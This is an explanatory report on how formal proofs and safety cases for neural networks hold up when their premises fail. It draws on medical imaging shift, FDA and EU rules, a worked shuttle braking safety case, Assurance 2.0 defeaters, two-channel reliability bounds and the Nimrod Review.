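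The networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital had taken an X-ray. This gave them a shortcut, because about 34% of the X-rays from one hospital system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other two. In the combined data from two of the systems, ranking X-rays by hospital alone placed one with pneumonia above one without it 86% of the time (an AUC of 0.86). A robustness proof would not reveal such a shortcut, because a network that relies on it can still give stable answers.

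A network can also become less useful at a new hospital even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose it detects 90% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90% of other patients. Among 1,000 patients at a hospital where 34% have pneumonia, it raises 306 correct alarms and 66 false ones, so 82% of alarms are right. Among 1,000 patients at a hospital where only 1% have pneumonia, it raises 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so only 8% are right, and doctors there would soon learn to ignore it.

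*Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* reports the same problem on a larger scale, in a 2025 comparison of 41 networks that outline brain tumours, tested at 32 institutions on six continents. Judged against how closely human experts agree with each other, most networks did well at most sites, but performance was poor at several sites. The top-ranked network failed on some cases even at institutions that had contributed training data. So even if a developer trained the network on a hospital's scans, the hospital can't assume that its patients' scans will fall inside the verified domain.

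Patients' characteristics are sometimes a better guide. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews six systems, all of which did somewhat worse on outside data, often because they raised more false alarms. One, a fracture detector trained on younger patients, raised many more false alarms among older ones. Any clinic can check a patient's age, so a manufacturer could usefully declare this limit.

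Many developers never test for such limits. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of the studies it covered tested their networks on external data, and none tested the effects of noise or a change of setting. The externally tested networks scored slightly higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The review suggests that teams with stronger methods may be more willing to test on external data.

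A clinical trial provides a different kind of evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Like field data from cars, the trial tested the whole system together, including how radiologists responded to the software.

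The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country. But a screening programme elsewhere can compare the women it screens, its machines and its radiologists with those in the trial, which is much easier than comparing its images with a set of pixel limits.

### Images that the software refuses

Many medical programs include an image-quality gate, a run-time monitor that rejects images too poor to interpret. Emma Beede and colleagues (2020) observed one in 11 Thai clinics, where nurses were using a Google system to screen for diabetic eye disease. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Most of the clinics had no dedicated room that staff could darken, so patients' pupils stayed small and the images came out dim.

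The gate worked as its designers intended and kept the network from assessing images unlike the good ones it was trained on. The problem was the fallback, which required patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist elsewhere. That could mean a long journey and a day off work. Nurses were also frustrated when rejected images looked readable to them. A manufacturer that counts only the network's errors would miss this harm.

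Setting a better threshold is difficult, partly because there is no agreed definition of good quality. *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review of AI that helps people take ultrasound images, finds that studies use different quality scores and reference standards. It also concludes that a system's benefit depends on how it prompts its users and what happens after a failure.

A quality gate can't detect most of the changes found in the hospital studies. For example, a sharp, well-exposed X-ray from an unfamiliar hospital will pass. Medical image files usually record the scanner model, its settings and the patient's age. A few lines of code could catch some of these cases by comparing those entries with the authorised conditions, though some entries may be missing or wrong.

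### Indications for use and off-label use

In the United States, a device's indications for use state the condition and the patients it is for. They are the nearest medical equivalent of an operational design domain (ODD). California permits driverless cars only inside their declared ODD, but a doctor who judges that an authorised device will help may legally use it on patients outside its indications, which is called off-label use.

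Federal law protects doctors' freedom to use a device on patients it isn't authorised for, because patients' needs often go beyond what manufacturers have tested. A doctor may have good reason to use a retinal program on a 15-year-old with diabetes, even if no such program is authorised for that age. The manufacturer can't promote this use, and its evidence may not apply. The doctor therefore becomes largely responsible for the decision, but is unlikely to know how the network behaves in teenagers.

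Under ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, part of the responsibility stays with the manufacturer, who must consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This includes unintended uses that result from predictable human behaviour, such as a busy clinic photographing patients in a bright room. The manufacturer should first try to make the design safe, then add protection such as an image-quality gate, and rely on warnings only after that. A warning in the manual against bright rooms would be a weak safeguard if most clinics have no dark room.

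A manufacturer could verify a network for every image its recommended camera can produce, but would still have to consider what happens when a clinic uses another camera. If the software refuses images from other cameras, the proof covers more of the software's actual use, but this excludes some patients whom a doctor might reasonably want to test.

### Planned changes and drift

Manufacturers often improve a network after they sell it, but a proof about the old network does not cover a retrained one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how they can get approval for such updates in advance. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Brown and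 Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some changes still require one.

Proofs could fit well into such a plan. For example, a manufacturer of a glucose predictor could promise to release a retrained network only if a verifier proves that more insulin never raises the predicted glucose. The FDA could assess that condition once, and the verifier could check it after every update. The plan would still need tests of accuracy on patients.

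Performance can also drift when nobody has changed the device, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to treat older patients. The manufacturer then has no modification to submit. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance from January 2025, addresses such drift by encouraging manufacturers to plan how they will monitor performance in use. Its recommendations are not binding, and the FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, which is for documents it will publish as resources permit.

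The EU's medical device regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. The AI Act will add duties, but later than planned. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the final approval of changes to the Act in June 2026. 송's *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (2026) explains that the duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 for standalone systems and in August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU laws regulate. The later date applies to most medical devices.

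Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, says the changes are more cosmetic than real and have mainly given Brussels more time. Wery (2026), in *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*, lists the removal of double regulation among the main points of the political agreement. This could matter to device makers because they are already subject to the medical device regulation.

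Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, hospitals must also ensure that input data are relevant and representative enough for the system's intended purpose, to the extent that they control those data. This is close to requiring a hospital to check that its data fall inside the verified domain, which it can do only if the manufacturer has described that domain in terms of patients and equipment.

The table shows what each set of rules requires when performance gets worse.

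| Rules | What triggers a duty | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| US incident reporting | The device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or a malfunction would probably do so if it recurred | The manufacturer reports to the FDA, normally within 30 days |
| FDA change control plan | The manufacturer wants to correct the network | It can update without a new submission if the authorised plan covers the change |
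| ISO 14971 | Experience in use reveals a new hazard, or a risk that is no longer acceptable | The manufacturer reassesses the risk and decides whether further protection is needed |
| EU medical device regulation | Less serious incidents become significantly more frequent or severe, in a way that could alter the balance of benefit and risk | The manufacturer reports the trend to the authorities |
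| EU AI Act, from August 2028 for most devices | A hospital has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions | The hospital informs the manufacturer and the authorities, and suspends use |

Most of these duties begin only after someone notices a problem, which can take a long time. Suppose a chest X-ray network used to detect 90% of pneumonia cases and now detects 80%. In a sample of 100 pneumonia cases, that is a drop of about 10 detections. Chance alone typically moves the count by about three, so 100 cases are roughly enough to recognise the decline. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, the hospital needs about 10,000 X-rays to find 100 cases, which takes 200 days at 50 X-rays a day. It also has to establish the correct diagnosis for patients the network cleared, or it won't learn about the missed cases.

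## How a safety case treats a claim whose premise has failed

When a hospital finds that a network has become less accurate, or a regulator finds that robotaxis are driving into closed lanes, someone has to decide how much of the earlier evidence still counts. Developers often set out this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. If the evidence includes a proof with a premise that has turned out to be false, then on a deductive view the proof no longer supports any claim that depends on that premise. On a probabilistic view, a proof makes faults less likely, and some of that benefit might remain.

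### A small safety case

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces structured safety cases to the 1970s, when assessors began to require an argument explaining how design and testing together make a system safe. Engineers developed notations for these arguments in the 1990s, including Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which is still widely used.

In GSN, each claim is a goal, and the most important goal is at the top. A strategy explains how several lower goals together support a higher one, and a solution points to a piece of evidence. Context describes the setting in which a goal must hold. An assumption is a statement the developers accept without giving evidence for it in the case.

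Suppose a neural network controls the brakes of a driverless shuttle on a hospital campus. The network's main purpose is to give passengers a smooth ride, but it must brake fully when an obstacle is close. The shuttle travels at up to 10 metres per second, and the network makes a decision every tenth of a second.

| Element | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Campus roads, speeds up to 10 m/s, stationary obstacles visible from at least 20 m | |
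| Goal 1 | The shuttle never hits an obstacle | Goals 2 to 5 |
| Strategy | Show that the shuttle starts braking early enough, then that it stops in the distance left | |
| Goal 2 | The network orders full braking for every speed from 0 to 10 m/s and every reported distance from 0 to 12 m | A verifier's proof |
| Goal 3 | The onboard program computes the function that the verifier examined | Comparison tests |
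| Goal 4 | The sensors report the correct speed and never overstate the distance by more than 0.5 m | Sensor tests |
| Goal 5 | A shuttle at 10 m/s that starts braking 10.5 m from an obstacle stops in time | A calculation |
| Assumption for Goal 5 | Full braking takes effect at once and slows the shuttle by at least 5 m/s² | None |

If the sensor reports more than 12 metres, the true distance is more than 11.5 metres. The shuttle travels at most 1 metre before the next decision, so it is still at least 10.5 metres away when it starts to brake. It needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop, which leaves half a metre to spare.

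When wet leaves cover the road, full braking slows the shuttle by only 4 metres per second squared. It then needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it can hit an obstacle at up to 4 metres per second. Goal 5 is false on that road, and Goal 1 is no longer supported. Goals 2, 3 and 4 are unaffected because none of them depends on the brakes.

Other failures would affect different parts of the case. If the shuttle reached 11 metres per second on a hill, Goal 2 would still be true but would not cover that speed. If engineers found a bug in the verifier, Goal 2 would lose its evidence, although the network might still have the property.

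The proof can also support a new argument. At speed v, the shuttle starts braking at least 11.5 − 0.1v metres from the obstacle. On wet leaves, it therefore stops in time if

v² / 8 ≤ 11.5 − 0.1v

which is true up to 9.2 metres per second. The verified domain already includes these speeds, so the engineers could limit the shuttle to 9 metres per second in the wet and reuse the proof without running the verifier again.

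### Defeaters in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's proposed method, is the clearest version of the deductive view. Every step in the argument should be deductive, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the higher claim must be too. Developers write any condition that a step depends on as a separate claim, called a side-claim. For the shuttle, one side-claim would state the braking rate.

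A reason to doubt part of a safety case is called a defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types by their target. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a report that the shuttle hit a bollard. An undermining defeater casts doubt on evidence, as a bug in the verifier would. An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the reasoning that allows the higher claim to be false even when all the lower claims are true. If the developers had forgotten to state the braking rate, the wet leaves would be an undercutting defeater.

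*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives rules for handling defeaters. A claim counts as "unsupported" as soon as someone attaches a defeater to it, even before any investigation. If the investigation refutes the defeater, the claim counts as supported again, and the record stays in the case for later reviewers. If it confirms the defeater, the developers must change the argument or the system, unless they can justify accepting the problem as a residual doubt.

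When a lower claim is false, the higher claim loses its support but may still be true. The argument shows that the shuttle is safe if its brakes are good enough. If they aren't, the shuttle may still avoid a collision, since the network may brake earlier than the proof requires.

Developers can accept a residual doubt only if its risk is low enough. Bloomfield and Rushby call a risk "significant" if it is above the threshold for concern on its own, and developers must then remove or reduce it. "Minor" risks are each below the threshold but could add up, so "10 might be OK, but not 100". They are "manageable" if their total stays below the threshold. "Negligible" risks are harmless even in large numbers. If a shuttle can hit a pedestrian at 4 metres per second on any wet autumn morning, the risk is surely significant.

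The deductive view can allow for small errors, as long as somebody calculates the margin. If the brakes slowed the shuttle at 4.9 metres per second squared instead of 5, the assumption would be false, but the shuttle would still stop within 10.2 metres. The developers can replace the assumption with a weaker one. Any rate of at least 4.8 is enough for Goal 5, so changing that one line makes the case sound again.

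Bloomfield and Rushby also let assessors attach probabilities to claims once the logic is sound. In their latest version, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they calculate confidence in a claim by multiplying confidence in the lower claim, the reasoning step and the side-claim. For example, values of 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9 give 0.684. If the side-claim is certainly false, its value is 0, so confidence in the claim is also 0, however good the proof is.

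Their formula for separate operating conditions, a weighted average, needs more care. In one example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another and 10% from everything else. Confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively, which gives an average of 90.5%. If assessors learned that the system always fails in the last group, the average would drop only to 82.5%. That is a reasonable estimate of the chance of surviving the next dangerous situation, if the weights reflect how often each kind occurs. It would be wrong to use it as confidence that the system is safe in all conditions, because the assessors would know that it isn't.

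Few people use the method so far. Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, cite a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way to gain confidence in a case.

### Proof as evidence of perfection

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives the most careful statement of the probabilistic view. Rushby is also one of the two people who developed Assurance 2.0, so the two views are less opposed than they appear.

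The work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The backup is much simpler and uses no software. Littlewood and Rushby therefore describe the main system, channel A, by the probability that it fails when the reactor needs it, and the backup, channel B, by the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that it would fail in at least one situation.

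The whole system fails only if both channels fail. If A fails with probability p_A and B has a fault with probability p_B, the system fails with probability at most p_A × p_B. The two can be multiplied because B either has a fault or doesn't, whatever the situation, so A failing on a difficult input doesn't change whether B has one. The failure rates of two ordinary programs can't safely be multiplied, since both tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. The product is an upper bound because it assumes that a faulty B always fails when A does.

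Some problems affect both channels, such as a shared sensor or a mistaken safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for these, so that

P(failure) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

They consider 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for p_A and 10⁻² for p_B plausible and cautious. The bound is then 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands.

A proof about B reduces p_B. Suppose assessors would put p_B at 0.1 without a proof and at 0.01 with a proof whose premise is true, and that B is certainly imperfect if the premise is false. The table shows how the bound depends on the chance that the premise is false, for a premise that concerns only B.

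| Chance that the premise is false | Bound without the proof | Bound with the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100% | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

In the middle row, for example, B is perfect with probability 0.8 × 0.99 if there is a proof, so p_B is about 0.21. The proof still helps when its premise is in doubt, but it cuts the bound by only about 25% in the middle row, compared with about 82% in the first. Once the premise is known to be false, the proof adds nothing, as the deductive view also holds. The two views differ only when the premise is in doubt. Assurance 2.0 suspends the claim until somebody resolves the doubt, while the probabilistic calculation gives a number that a decision-maker can use in the meantime.

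It also matters whether A and B both rely on the premise. If they do, the doubt belongs in C. In this cautious model, a 20% doubt would then raise the bound above 20%, and no proof about B could reduce it. The shuttle's braking rate is such a premise, because a second braking controller would have to use the same tyres on the same leaves.

Littlewood and Rushby stress that a proven program may still be imperfect, because the proof relates it to a specification that may be wrong. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, defines perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment. A channel that is perfect on dry roads may fail on wet ones, so assessors can't carry its probability of perfection over to new conditions.

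An assessor's beliefs about the two channels may also depend on each other, as *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) discusses. Poor results for A can make an assessor wonder whether the developers understood the requirements for B. Littlewood and Rushby describe one remedy for this difficulty, which is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is too can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

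### Finding a false assumption in service

Engineers can respond to a false assumption only if they notice it. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one in control could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device could have warned the crew, but the aircraft's warning logic ignored it unless both computers had failed.

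Littlewood and Rushby use this incident to argue for monitoring the claims and assumptions in the safety case, such as those about how much fuel each tank should hold, rather than each component's own requirements. The components can meet their requirements while the aircraft is in danger.

A developer therefore needs to record which assumptions a network's claims depend on. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) provide a method in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. AMLAS has six stages, from defining the network's role in the larger system to deploying it, and a developer who follows them produces 34 items of evidence. It also supplies GSN patterns for the argument. The argument's main claim is that the network meets its safety requirements in a defined operating context, so evidence for dry roads doesn't support a claim about wet ones. *Ergo,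 SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. SMIRK has an out-of-distribution detector, which connects the written argument to a check during operation.

The shuttle shows a limit of a safety case that covers only the network. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS always bases safety requirements on the network's performance and robustness. The braking rate is neither of these and belongs in the safety case for the vehicle, where engineers used it to calculate that the network should brake at 12 metres. The network still meets this requirement on wet leaves, but the requirement is wrong there.

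UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products written mainly by the engineer Philip Koopman, covers the whole system and requires developers to keep checking its safety case after deployment, using safety performance indicators. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain that each indicator compares a measurement from the product's life with a threshold and links the result to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false.

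For the shuttle, an indicator could record the braking rate whenever the shuttle brakes fully and raise an alarm if the rate falls below 5 metres per second squared. Engineers call this a leading indicator because it can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. The number of collisions is a lagging indicator. A reading below the threshold would show that the assumption is false, and under the rules of Assurance 2.0 the goal that the shuttle never hits an obstacle would then become unsupported. But the indicator works only when the shuttle brakes fully, so it would record nothing if the shuttle never did so between September and the first wet leaves.

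Indicators can be wrong or badly chosen, so Ratiu and colleagues add further monitors that act as defeaters for the claim that the indicators are adequate.

### Updating confidence during operation

An ordinary indicator gives a yes-or-no result. *CUBICS* (2026) points out that most run-time monitors work this way and don't estimate how likely a failure has become. It may also be unclear which conditions the system is in, for example whether a damp road counts as wet.

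Researchers have tried to address failed premises with dynamic assurance cases, which update confidence while the system operates. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney, Pai and colleagues, 2020) calculates how confident a safety crew should be in stated properties of an aircraft that uses an image network. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) applies a related idea to autonomous taxiing, using measurements from operation to revise the original risk assessment.

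Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, give a detailed example. Their network detects traffic cones at roadworks, and found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in tests before deployment. They represent confidence in its performance as three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the claim is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. With r successes and s failures, these are

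belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The tests give a belief of 0.956. During operation, the method checks camera frames in groups of ten and counts a frame as a failure if the network misses at least half of the nearby cones. A group with one failure gets a belief of 9/12 = 0.75.

If Herd and Heinemann added these ten results to the earlier ones, the estimated success rate would barely change, from 95.62% to 95.60%, and a serious problem could go unnoticed for a long time. They therefore use a rule that lowers belief immediately after a failure and lets it recover slowly as good results accumulate. They acknowledge that this departs from standard probability theory in order to respond quickly.

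This is a sensible way to trigger a warning, but it has two weaknesses when a premise is false. First, the method needs the true number of cones, which a simulator provides but a car on the road doesn't have. Second, confidence recovers even when nobody has fixed anything. After a few dry days, a method like this would report growing confidence in the shuttle's brakes, although the assumption would still be false on the next wet morning. Gradual recovery suits a claim about an average, such as how many cones the network finds, but a claim about every case should stay suspended until somebody has dealt with the counterexample.

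### What developers do next

Once engineers confirm that a premise is false, they can restrict the system, add a monitor, verify the system again or withdraw it. For the shuttle, the quickest response is to limit its speed to 9 metres per second in the wet, which needs no new proof. California's Department of Motor Vehicles similarly barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026. The shuttle's limit depends on somebody recognising wet conditions, so the engineers may also need a monitor, such as a rain sensor that lowers the speed limit automatically.

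Keeping the original speed would require verifying the network again. Braking at a reported 14 metres leaves at least 14 − 0.5 − 1 = 12.5 metres, exactly the distance needed on wet leaves, so the new input box would have to extend to 14 metres. The network may not have the property there, because nobody trained it to brake fully at that distance. If retraining doesn't fix this, or if nobody knows how slippery the road can get, the operator should withdraw the shuttle until the leaves are gone.

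How much of the case engineers must redo depends on what they change. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends recording the assumptions that each piece of evidence depends on. With that record, a component that still meets the same contract with its neighbours needs only a local check. For example, a retrained network would need a new proof of Goal 2 and new comparison tests. Replacing the distance sensor with a camera would change the network's inputs, so Goals 2, 3 and 4 would all need new evidence. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes linking monitoring during operation to updates of the case.

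A safety case can set out a good procedure for handling false premises and still probably fail to respond in time. Barrett and colleagues studied a safety case for an AI system that might help with cyberattacks. One of its claims was that the developer would take a dangerous function offline within a week if a new kind of attack made the case false. That required detecting the attack within a day, revising the case within five days and removing the function within one more day. Barrett and colleagues were 48%, 81% and 56% confident in these steps, respectively. Each step depends on the previous one, so the overall confidence is 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or about 22%.

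### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Its safety case had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review in 2009, called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". As quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he found that it missed the key dangers. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

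Critics consider this a weakness of the whole approach. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and a long document can make everyone feel safer. Sujan et al. (2016) report studies suggesting there is little evidence that safety cases work as a tool for regulators. Nancy Leveson, who signed the letter against Fetzer in 1989, is among the best-known critics.

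Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replies that Leveson's criticism gives too much weight to the Nimrod and too little to research that found benefits. He adds that nobody can easily prove that a safety case prevented an accident, since major accidents are rare and the prevented ones never happen. Haddon-Cave's findings support part of this reply, since he concluded that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and avoided the loss of XV230. But the lack of data makes it hard either to condemn safety cases or to recommend them.

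To keep developers from looking only for evidence that their system is safe, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a separate team to write a countercase, which argues that it is unsafe. That team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. For the shuttle, the proof would give the team little reason to search for a speed and distance at which the network fails to brake, so they would probably start with the sensors and the brakes. A single test stop on a wet road would have been enough to find a defeater.
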